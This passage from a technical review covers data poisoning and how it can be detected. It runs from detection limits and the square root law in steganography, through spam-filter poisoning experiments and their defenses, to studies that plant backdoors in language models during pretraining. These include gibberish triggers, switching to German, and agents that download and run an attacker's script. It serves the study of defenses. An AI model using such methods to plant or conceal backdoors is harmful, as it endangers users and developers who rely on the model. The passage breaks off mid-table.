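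These boundaries describe the limit as n grows indefinitely, and they are not always accurate at a billion documents. At a shift of 3.1, a corpus with 250 bad documents would have, on average, one benign score and 0.5 bad scores above 6, so nobody could reliably tell it from a clean corpus. At a shift of 4, it would have about six bad scores above 6, and detection would usually succeed. Donoho and Jin warned that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their examples on the detectable side, the expected signal with ten billion items is still below the approximate level for an alarm.

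The estimate for identification is more reliable. At a shift of 5.5, a cutoff of 5.5 would flag about 125 of the 250 bad documents and 19 benign ones, so most flags would be correct.

### Scores that do not fit the model

Real scores rarely follow two bell curves of the same shape. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives the boundary for a much wider range of distributions and shows that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. The spread of the bad scores matters as well as their average. If bad scores vary more than benign ones, some of them land far out in the tail, where benign scores are rare. For 250 bad items in a billion, the theoretical boundary for the shift drops to zero when the bad scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so bad items could be detectable as a group even if they looked no more suspicious than benign ones on average.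 When some bad items produce a stronger signal than others, the strongest ones determine whether detection is possible.

The calculations also assume that the scores are independent. Web pages often contain copied text, so a benign template that looks suspicious may appear thousands of times and produce an excess of high scores. Higher criticism can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated. If the tester knows the correlations or can estimate them well, a modified version can exploit them.

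More fundamentally, the model gives each item one score and ignores how items resemble each other. Donoho and Jin simulated 1,000 variables, each measured 500 times. In one simulation, five of the variables were correlated with each other at 0.25 and the rest were unrelated. Each of the five had the same distribution as all the others, so testing one variable at a time could not detect them. Applying higher criticism to all 499,500 pairwise correlations still detected the group well.

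Bad items are still rare when a detector compares documents in pairs. A billion documents form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and 250 bad documents account for only 31,125 of them. Comparing pairs can still help because two bad documents that look ordinary separately may be far more alike than any two benign documents. Poison that follows a common pattern may therefore be easier to find than the boundaries suggest. Spectral methods try to exploit this by looking for a direction that many examples share.

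### The square root law

A simpler test, which just averages all the scores, leads to a rule about how much can stay hidden as a collection grows. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If a share ε of the items is shifted by μ, the average rises by εμ. In standard deviations, the signal is

z = εμ√n

Suppose the bad items escape detection as long as z stays below a fixed limit. For a given μ, the largest share that can escape detection is then proportional to 1/√n, so the largest number of items is proportional to √n. This is the square root law. With μ = 1 and a limit of one standard deviation, the largest number is 100 in a collection of 10,000 (1%), 1,000 in a million (0.1%), and about 31,600 in a billion (0.003%).

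Under this law, an attacker who needs a constant share of the corpus becomes easier to detect as the corpus grows, while one who needs only a constant number of documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, becomes harder to detect. With μ = 1, 250 poisoned documents produce a signal of 2.5 standard deviations in a collection of 10,000, 0.25 in a million, and 0.008 in a billion. A fixed share of 0.1% produces signals of 0.1, 1, and 32 standard deviations in collections of the same sizes.

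Higher criticism improves on the average but does not escape the law when μ is fixed. Rewriting the first boundary formula in terms of μ gives a detectable number of about

√n × e^(−μ²/2)

For μ = 2 that is 0.14√n, or roughly 4,300 documents in a billion. The number is smaller than for the average, but it still grows with the square root of n.

A different argument shows that no other test of the scores can do much better. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the two distributions describe the whole set of scores with and without the bad items. For any test whatsoever,

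false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

For independent scores that follow shifted bell curves, D is at most nε²(e^(μ²) − 1). The share is squared because the mixture loses as much probability in some places as it gains in others, so the first-order differences cancel. This bound stays constant as n grows if ε falls as 1/√n, which is the square root law again. Unlike the detection boundary, the bound is valid for any n. With 250 bad documents in a billion and μ = 2, D is at most 0.0034, so the two error rates of any test add up to at least 0.96, compared with 1 for guessing.

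### Hidden messages in images and radio signals

The square root law got its name in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files such as photographs. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considered a sender who spreads a hidden message over some of N images, and an investigator who wants to know whether any of the images contain hidden data. The investigator has a program that imperfectly estimates what proportion of each image's maximum capacity is filled with hidden data. If the sender uses a share s of the images and fills each to a proportion p, the estimates follow a sparse mixture in which a share s is shifted by p.

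The average estimate rises by s × p, the size of the message as a proportion of the total capacity. If the investigator takes the average, it therefore makes no difference whether the sender fills a few images or puts a little into each, and the total that can be hidden safely grows as √N. Ker found the same growth for a test that counts the estimates above zero and for one that compares how well the mixture and a clean distribution fit the data.

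Later work applied the law to single files instead of collections of files. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, the amount of hidden data a file can safely hold should, under the right conditions, be proportional to the square root of the file's size. El-Arsh and colleagues give the example of a file with four times as many elements, which can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection, so the message takes up half as large a share of the file.

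Neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a proof that treats them as independent does not describe real photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* deals with files in which each element depends statistically on the one before it. The relevant quantity is the Fisher information, I, which measures how quickly the statistics of a file change when somebody starts altering it. Filler and Fridrich (2009), in *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography*, use it to compare hiding methods that alter each element independently. If a method alters a small share γ of n elements, then

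D ≈ nIγ²/2

When D is fixed, the number of alterations, γn, is proportional to √(n/I). A method with four times the Fisher information can make only half as many alterations at the same risk, but both methods follow the square root law.

The same limit applies to a radio sender who wants an eavesdropper to hear only noise. The eavesdropper measures the average power of n readings, and the chance variation of that average shrinks as 1/√n, so the sender has to reduce the signal's power at the same rate. At low power, the number of bits per reading is proportional to the power, so n readings carry a total proportional to √n. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014) state in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* that a sender can reliably transmit on the order of √n bits without detection, and that one who tries to send more will either be caught or be unintelligible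 to the receiver.

They then asked how much the sender gains if the eavesdropper does not know when to listen. The sender secretly picks one of T time slots, each with n readings. The eavesdropper has to watch every slot and raise the alarm threshold, because among many slots, noise alone will make some unusually loud. The safe amount increases from √n to √(n log T), as long as this is less than n. Going from 1,000 slots to a million raises it by only about 41%. Hiding a concentrated burst somewhere in a large collection therefore helps a sender much less than the collection's size suggests, provided that the other side checks every part.

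### When more can stay hidden

The square root law fails if the sender knows the distribution of innocent files exactly, because the sender can then, in principle, give files with a hidden message the same distribution. In the sparse-mixture model, G then equals F, and the scores don't change however many bad items are added. The amount that can be hidden safely becomes proportional to n. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* calls such an exact match unlikely for complex media such as photographs, since neither side knows their distribution perfectly. Matching only the scores from a particular check is much easier. For example, a filter that looked for German would have given the poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues the same scores as clean ones.

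A detector's uncertainty about the noise level has a similar effect. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies a channel that flips some of the transmitted bits at random. If everyone knows the exact error rate, the sender can hide on the order of √n bits. If the error rate can lie anywhere within a known range, the sender can hide an amount proportional to n, under suitable conditions on the two channels. An eavesdropper who sees slightly more errors than usual cannot tell whether somebody is transmitting or the channel's error rate is higher, and listening for longer doesn't help.

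Ker ran into the same problem with images. If a detector overestimates by a small amount b on every innocent image, its output looks the same as if somebody had filled a proportion b of every image with hidden data. The average error was only 0.00018 on one set of 14,000 photographs, but 0.005 or more on some other kinds of image. Combining many images then produced many false alarms. Training the detector on the right kind of image removes the error, but the investigator has to know which kind that is.

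For a developer checking a web corpus, error in the estimated benign average may matter more than the square root law itself. Suppose bad documents score one standard deviation above benign ones, and the developer's estimate of the benign average is off by 0.001 standard deviations. That error is as large as the effect of a million bad documents in a billion, a share of 0.1%. If the developer knew the average exactly, only about 31,600 bad documents could go undetected under the square root law. Once the corpus exceeds about a million documents, uncertainty about the benign average exceeds the sampling noise, and collecting more text of the same kind no longer makes the test more sensitive.

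Averages are also unreliable when a detector occasionally makes very large errors. If the probability of an error larger than x falls only as x^(−ν), with ν between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the average converges more slowly. The safe amount then grows as N^(1/ν) instead of √N. Ker estimated ν at 1.61 for one image detector, which gives an exponent of 0.62. With 100 times as many images, a sender could hide about 17 times as much, compared with 10 times under the square-root law. This weakness is specific to averaging, and under the other two tests that Ker studied, the safe amount still grows as √N.

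The answer can also depend on whether we count altered elements or hidden bits. In some models, the sender can hide on the order of √n log n bits, because the choice of which elements to alter carries information in addition to the alterations themselves. Che and colleagues caution against treating the square root law as universal, and attribute much of the disagreement to different ideas about which hiding methods are realistic. El-Arsh and colleagues state that the law holds for any hiding method and any detector, but that claim is too broad given these exceptions.

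The law also assumes that someone combines the evidence from many items. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argue that the amount a sender can hide depends on the detector as much as on the channel. They describe detectors that examine each item separately and raise an alarm if any one looks suspicious, which they considered typical of real systems at the time. With such a detector, whether an image passes doesn't depend on how many similar images came before it, so the amount the sender can safely hide is proportional to the number of images. Similarly, a document-level filter admits any number of poisoned documents that score below its cutoff, even when the excess of slightly raised scores would be obvious across the whole corpus.

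## Experiments on spam filters

Spam filters usually judge each email by itself, so a flood of legitimate mail does not help a spam message get through. But the filter adds up evidence from individual words, so a spammer can dilute the evidence within a message by adding innocent ones. This padding does not change the filter itself. When a filter learns from incoming mail, however, spammers write part of its training set, which can change how it treats other people's messages.

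### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

A Bayesian filter learns from messages labeled as spam or legitimate. Suppose it has 1,000 of each, and the word "refinance" appears in 100 spam messages and one legitimate message. The word is then 100 times as common in spam. If a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before its words are considered, and "refinance" is its only informative word, the probability that it is spam is about 99%.

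Now a spammer adds words that appear in 50 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Each of them halves the odds, so after k such words

odds of spam = 100 × (1/2)^k

Five innocent words reduce the probability of spam to 76%, seven to 44%, and ten to 9%. The evidence from "refinance" is as strong as before, but the other words outweigh it. Neutral words, which are equally common in spam and legitimate mail, leave the odds unchanged, so making a message longer doesn't necessarily help the spammer.

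The method treats every word as independent evidence, which can give weak evidence far too much weight. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined POPFile, a free filter that counted each repetition of a word separately. The filter had put the odds that one real spam message was spam at about 5,800 to 1. A word only 1.15 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, counted 1,000 times, shifted those odds toward legitimate mail by a factor of about 10^62, and the filter let the message through. Limiting how often a word counts in one message would prevent this.

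SpamBayes, another free filter, counts only whether a word appears in a message. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe its method. If a word appears in S_w of S spam messages and L_w of L legitimate ones, its raw score is

raw score = (S_w / S) / (S_w / S + L_w / L)

A score of 0 means that the word appears only in legitimate mail, and 1 means only in spam. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words toward a preset value, because one or two appearances prove little. With common settings, for a word found in n training messages,

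score = (0.5 + n × raw score) / (1 + n)

SpamBayes judges a message by the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, using at most 150 and ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, once to test for spam and once to test for legitimate mail. In theory, Fisher's method does badly when a few bad items are mixed with many benign ones, but ignoring nearly neutral words removes much of the noise from the benign ones.

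The final score also runs from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. A message with five words scored 0.99 and five scored 0.01 gets 0.5 because the two tests cancel out. Padding a spam message with low-scoring words should therefore change its label to "unsure" before changing it to legitimate.

### How many innocent words it took

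Paul Graham, whose essays popularized Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that padding spam would fail because the most innocent words are the names of each person's friends and the vocabulary of their job, which a spammer can't know. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviews early tests of this argument, including his own from 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the modified copies got through. He did better when he could see which copies had arrived, but he had to send one user 10,000 messages to find a small set of words that worked. Blocking remote images in email removed that feedback.

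Padding worked better in other experiments from 2004. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. They then added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message that both filters caught, generating 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes began to fail at about 50 added words, and it failed with fewer when the words came from a list of common English words instead of a whole dictionary.

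Meyer (2004) repeated the test with common words, first using similar public archives and then his own mail. He reported the results in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. Each cell below shows how many of 1,000 versions SpamBayes labeled spam, followed by how many it labeled legitimate. It labeled the rest "unsure".

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, dictionary words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, public archives | Meyer, own mail |
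|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 142 / 0 | 941 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 7 / 319 | 657 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 0 | 0 / 943 | 0 / 781 | 505 / 0 |
| 200 | 0 / 269 | 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 986 | 387 / 0 |
| 400 | 0 / 858 | 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 975 | 173 / 0 |

With Meyer's own mail as training data, no version passed as legitimate, which fits Graham's argument. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the original message scored 0.998 with his mail but only 0.928 with the public archives, just above the cutoff for spam. The message also had very little header information (the technical record of where an email came from), which filters normally use. Meyer suspected that Wittel and Wu had trained SpamBayes on every message, which he considered a poor method. When he trained it on his own mail, using only the messages it misclassified or marked "unsure", it still caught 918 of the 1,000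 versions with 400 added words.

In a much larger 2005 study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a Bayesian filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. A maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but it sets them all together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. Both had a false positive rate of 10%, which Lowd and Meek attributed partly to labeling mistakes. They then calculated from the weights how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

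Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. Words that are frequent in general English worked, but the attacker needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better. With the best source of such words, 112 were enough for the Bayesian filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see the filter's decisions needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, after more than 60,000 tests. The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail, but it relied more heavily on particular words, so an attacker who found those words needed fewer of them.

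Padding reduced the amount of spam that the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on mail that included padded spam, the filters blocked almost as much as before the attack. However, the padding in both training and testing came from the same list of 1,000 words, so the experiment shows only that filters can recover from words they have already seen in spam. A spammer with a new list would get more spam through until the next retraining.

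### Padding and newer filters

Spammers can add text that the recipient never sees, so padding no longer has to make the message look odd. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 report by Cisco's security research group, Talos, covers 17 months of monitoring such text. Hidden text was far more common in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. This comparison does not show how much padded spam gets through, because it used messages that customers had reclassified, which are not a random sample of email. It also included hidden images and alternative layouts, which ordinary newsletters contain too. The main remedy is to remove invisible text before scoring, which undoes the dilution. The attempt to hide text can also be evidence against the sender.

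Language models do not simply add up word scores, so the old counts are a poor guide to how much padding they can withstand. In one example from Cisco Talos, a very small hidden addition to a phishing message changed its intent, as described by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, from neutral to positive. The model had received the email's entire source code, including the parts invisible to a reader. One example with an old model is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the harmless part can have an effect without being longer than the harmful part.

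Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, as spam filters. They inserted innocent words, or sentences built from them, at various points in spam messages and concluded that both models were vulnerable. But the filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message, so text inserted at the beginning could push all the spam past that limit, and text added at the end of a long email would go unread. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of dilution from the effect of cutting messages short.

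In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six neural-network filters on three collections of email, with changes ranging from single characters to whole AI-written paragraphs. They cite an earlier experiment in which small character changes reduced a filter's accuracy on one collection from 99% to 40%, so a spammer may not need to dilute the message. They also cite earlier work in which filters that divide an email into segments withstood added words better than filters that score the whole message at once.

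### Contaminating the training mail

Retraining a filter on padded spam can make it reject legitimate mail, because it also learns to treat innocent words as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming reports a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training mail. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, as the filter flagged more legitimate messages. In a demonstration by Guillion and Graham-Cumming, a user's correct reports of three padded spam messages were enough to make a filter reject a particular friendly email.

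Graham-Cumming also tried to contaminate a filter so that it would let more spam through. He used 10,075 of his own messages and added junk meant to lower the scores of all spam words at once. It took 341,700 junk messages, about 34 for every real one, to reduce the share of spam caught from 99.80% to just under 97%.

Nelson and colleagues did far more damage with far fewer messages. They trained SpamBayes on samples from a public collection of 92,189 emails, of which 52,790 were spam. Their attacker could write the text of emails but not choose their headers, and the user always labeled the attack emails as spam. These labels were correct, so more careful labeling would not have helped. The attacker wanted the filter to reject legitimate mail, so that the user would either miss a particular message or find the filter so unreliable that they would turn it off and see all the spam.

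The broad version of the attack used emails that each contained tens of thousands of words likely to occur in ordinary mail. In the main experiment, the clean training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. After 101 attack emails were added, about 1% of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. These emails used a list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. A simulated attack with every possible word soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues regard an "unsure" label on a legitimate message as nearly as bad as a spam label, because the user must search for the message or sort through more mail by hand.

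The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack's share of the text was much larger. At 204 emails, the attack based on the discussion groups made up about 2% of the messages but contained 6.4 times as much text as the whole clean training set, or about 86% of the combined text. The share of messages is still the right unit for predicting the effect on SpamBayes, since the filter counts how many messages contain a word. The amount of text matters more to a defender looking for unusual emails, and messages of that length are easy to notice.

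The formula for word scores shows why so few messages were enough. The table applies it to 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages.

| Clean messages containing the word | Score before | After 1 attack email | After 101 attack emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| 20 legitimate, no spam | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 legitimate, 100 spam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The attack barely affects common words, but it turns fairly rare innocent words into strong evidence of spam. An ordinary email contains many such words.

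Under the same formula, whether the count or the share of poisoned emails matters depends on whether the word appears in clean mail. With ten times as much clean mail, the word in the middle row would appear in 200 legitimate messages. The same 101 attack emails would then raise its score only to 0.34, and reaching 0.83 would take about 1,010. For words that occur in clean mail at a steady rate, the attacker therefore needs a fixed share to reach a given score. For a word that clean mail never contains, 101 emails give a score of 0.995 however large the training set is. This matches the explanation of why backdoors with rare triggers can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

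The targeted version of the attack aimed at one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of its words and sent spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate emails with a training set of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails (6% of the clean set) and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

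In these tests the targeted attack used a larger share of the messages than the broad one, but its emails could be much shorter. It also didn't affect how the filter handled most other mail. A user will soon notice if the filter misplaces a third of all legitimate mail, but may not notice that one particular bid never arrived.

### Rejecting messages that reduce accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures what each new message does to a filter. It has four steps:

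1. Draw 20 messages at random for training and 50 others for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times with fresh samples, and reject the new message if it causes substantially more errors on average.

Each decision concerns a single document, but the evidence comes from testing trained models. The training set is kept small so that one message's influence is not diluted. One message among 10,000 has almost no effect on a filter, but one among 21 makes up nearly 5% of the training data.

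In a preliminary test, the defense caught every broad attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each type of attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cutoff between the two values separated them. The test was small, however, and the gap of 2.4 messages might not persist in a more varied collection of mail.

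The defense failed to distinguish targeted attack emails from ordinary spam. The attack changed how the filter would classify a particular future email, and the 50 test messages were unlikely to include anything like it. A larger test set would help only if it contained similar messages. Backdoors in language models are hard to find for the same reason.

Measuring one message at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. In the middle row of the table above, a single attack email raises the word's score from 0.02 to 0.07, which would rarely change a message's label. After 101 attack emails the score is 0.83, but removing any one of them leaves it at 0.83. Each attack email therefore looks harmless when tested alone, and the defender can see the damage only by adding or removing many of them together.

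Testing against 20 messages avoids this problem when each attack email does a lot of harm, as the broad ones did. If the harm is spread thinly over many emails, each may do no more damage than the loss of 4.4 messages that ordinary spam sometimes causes, and a cutoff low enough to catch them would reject ordinary spam too. A defender could instead pool emails and test whole batches, but enough of the attack emails would have to be in the same batch, and a bad result would still not show which messages to remove.

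### Adjusting the thresholds

The other defense leaves the attack emails in the training set and changes the cutoffs. A broad attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the ranking of messages may still be usable even when the default cutoffs of 0.15 and 0.9 are not. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and scored the other half with it. They counted spam below a cutoff and legitimate mail above it as errors. They set the lower cutoff where spam made up 5% of the errors and the upper one where it made up 95%, and also tried 10% and 90%.

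This protected legitimate mail well. At every attack strength tested, from 0.1% to 10% of the training set, the filter labeled no legitimate messages as spam and only a moderate number as "unsure". But it also labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training mail. The attack had probably raised the scores of some legitimate messages so far that the upper cutoff had to move above most of the spam. The user would therefore have to sort nearly all the spam by hand.

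## Experiments that poison language models during pretraining

Researchers can use a short calculation to predict what attack emails will do to a Bayesian spam filter, but they have no such formula for a large language model. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, when it learns from hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of general text. To measure the effect of poison at this stage, researchers have to train models on poisoned text and test them. This is expensive, so they do few training runs and use models that are small by commercial standards.

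### Early experiments with a fixed share

The earlier experiments fixed the poison share and checked whether the planted behavior survived in the finished chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned these text predictors into chatbots through post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The attacker had no access to the post-training data.

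The researchers planted four behaviors, each in separate models. After post-training, one trigger made models write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat the prompt, which can reveal confidential instructions. A third attack, which used no trigger, shifted models' answers to comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable. The fourth attack failed to make models comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, poisoned models did not consistently give a higher share of unsafe answers than clean ones, although their answers often became incoherent.

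Zhang and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned data for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens. At 0.0001%, it had no clear effect.

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so each share of poison corresponded to a single absolute amount. The results are therefore consistent with the poison's effect depending on either its share or its absolute amount.

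### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues distinguished between the two rules by enlarging the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

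The planted behavior was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 200 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the level at which they found the text noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size and amount of training text. With 100, the attack failed. Because the increase is averaged over passages, it does not give an attack success rate.

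The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training in all the models, after they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. This was clearest with 500 poisoned documents, where the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout training.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs could stay constant across model sizes because two effects cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which could weaken the poison, but they also learn more from each example. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text partly test this, because they vary the text without changing the model. The attack was about equally effective across that fourfold range, so additional clean text seems to have little effect, at least for small models.

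With 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens, the largest model read about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next. The smallest model, on its shortest run, read about 24 million. If clean training quickly erased what a model had learned about the trigger, the longer gaps should have weakened the attack, but they did not. This suggests that a model loses very little of the backdoor over a billion tokens of clean text, though it does not explain why.

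### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an unusually simple behavior because any disordered output counts as success, so Souly and colleagues also tested the switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining, with poison mixed in, from a saved copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many points in its training.

In the main test, the researchers resumed training halfway through and continued for 300 steps, each of which updated the model's parameters once after it processed a batch of 1,024 text sequences. The share of poisoned sequences ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. Attack success rates were similar in runs that had processed the same number of poisoned sequences, even though a run at 0.1% had to process about 50 times as much text as a run at 5% to reach that number.

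That comparison is a weaker test than it sounds, because all the runs started from a model already trained on 71,000 clean batches, and 300 more increased the total by less than half a percent. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of earlier clean training. They took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. At the same learning rate (the size of each update), four batches were enough for a high attack success rate in all three, even though the last copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

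Four full batches contain about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. This may be partly because the poison was so concentrated. In the runs with mixed batches, the model needed more poisoned sequences when they made up a larger proportion of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of successive updates matters as well as the number of examples. A hundred poisoned sequences produce one update if they are all in the same batch, but contribute to a hundred updates if each is in a separate batch.

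Packing poisoned documents into the same batch is unlikely to matter when they are scattered across the web. With batches the size of Pythia's, a corpus of 260 billion tokens fills about 124,000 batches, and 250 documents placed at random would probably all land in different ones. An attacker therefore gets close to the most efficient arrangement without any effort.

### What later training removes

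Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps.

In a run that started near the end of Pythia's training, with five batches of poison, the poison's effect declined roughly logarithmically over the clean steps that followed. At that rate, the effect falls about as much between 100 and 1,000 clean steps as between 10 and 100, so each further reduction of the same size takes ten times as much training as the last.

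Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by testing phrases similar to the trigger. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after such phrases. These mistakes soon became rare again, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Post-training removed much more of the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of questions in German answered in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. However, these examples directly contradicted the planted behavior, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot choose the training data so well.

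Zhang and colleagues may have failed to plant compliance with harmful requests for a similar reason, since safety training consists largely of examples of how to respond to such requests. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a gibberish trigger. If this explanation is right, a backdoor's chances of survival depend less on how much clean training follows than on whether that training includes the situation where the backdoor operates.

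### Planting a command in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out requests by issuing commands to a computer. After the complete training process, they tested the agents for a more specific and more dangerous planted behavior. The agents would issue a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for correct solutions. Only the pretraining text contained poison. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place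 in something the agent reads.

Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let it try each one 32 times. Their main measure is the share of requests on which the command appeared at least once, since an attacker may need only one success. This share is much higher than the success rate for a single attempt. The table shows both measures for a poison share of 0.1% of tokens, after all post-training and averaged over three runs.

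| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare symbols, 32 attempts | Rare symbols, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two triggers are hard to compare because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare symbols appeared with unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the task rather than the trigger. The poison still caused the behavior, since models trained without it never produced the attacker's command in either test.

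Every model in the table trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the differences between rows come from model size or chance. Chance plays a large part; with the rare symbols, the three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and one run of the smallest model reached 3.6%. The increase with size is much clearer with the file path. Zhang and colleagues had found a clear increase with size for only one of their four behaviors, repeating prompts.

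The design of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. The largest agent's result for the file path was 3.2% instead of 92.7% when differently designed documents made up the same 0.1% of tokens. Predicting the outcome from the number or share of poisoned documents therefore also requires some knowledge of what they contain.

Post-training did not remove this backdoor. For the largest agent with the file path as the trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimization and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare symbols as the trigger, the rate was only 0.4% after pretraining and rose to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the model not yet having learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested the model only before post-training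 could therefore miss the backdoor even with the right trigger.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, poisoned and clean models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% and 58.3% on standard benchmarks. When the rare trigger symbols were removed from the requests, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

### Less poison in the agents

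Hu and colleagues then used less poison, with the rare symbols as the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on less text, roughly in proportion to their size. Each row of the table shows a single one of these runs. The count in the last row is an estimate based on the average document length of about 200 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success in 32 attempts |
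|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
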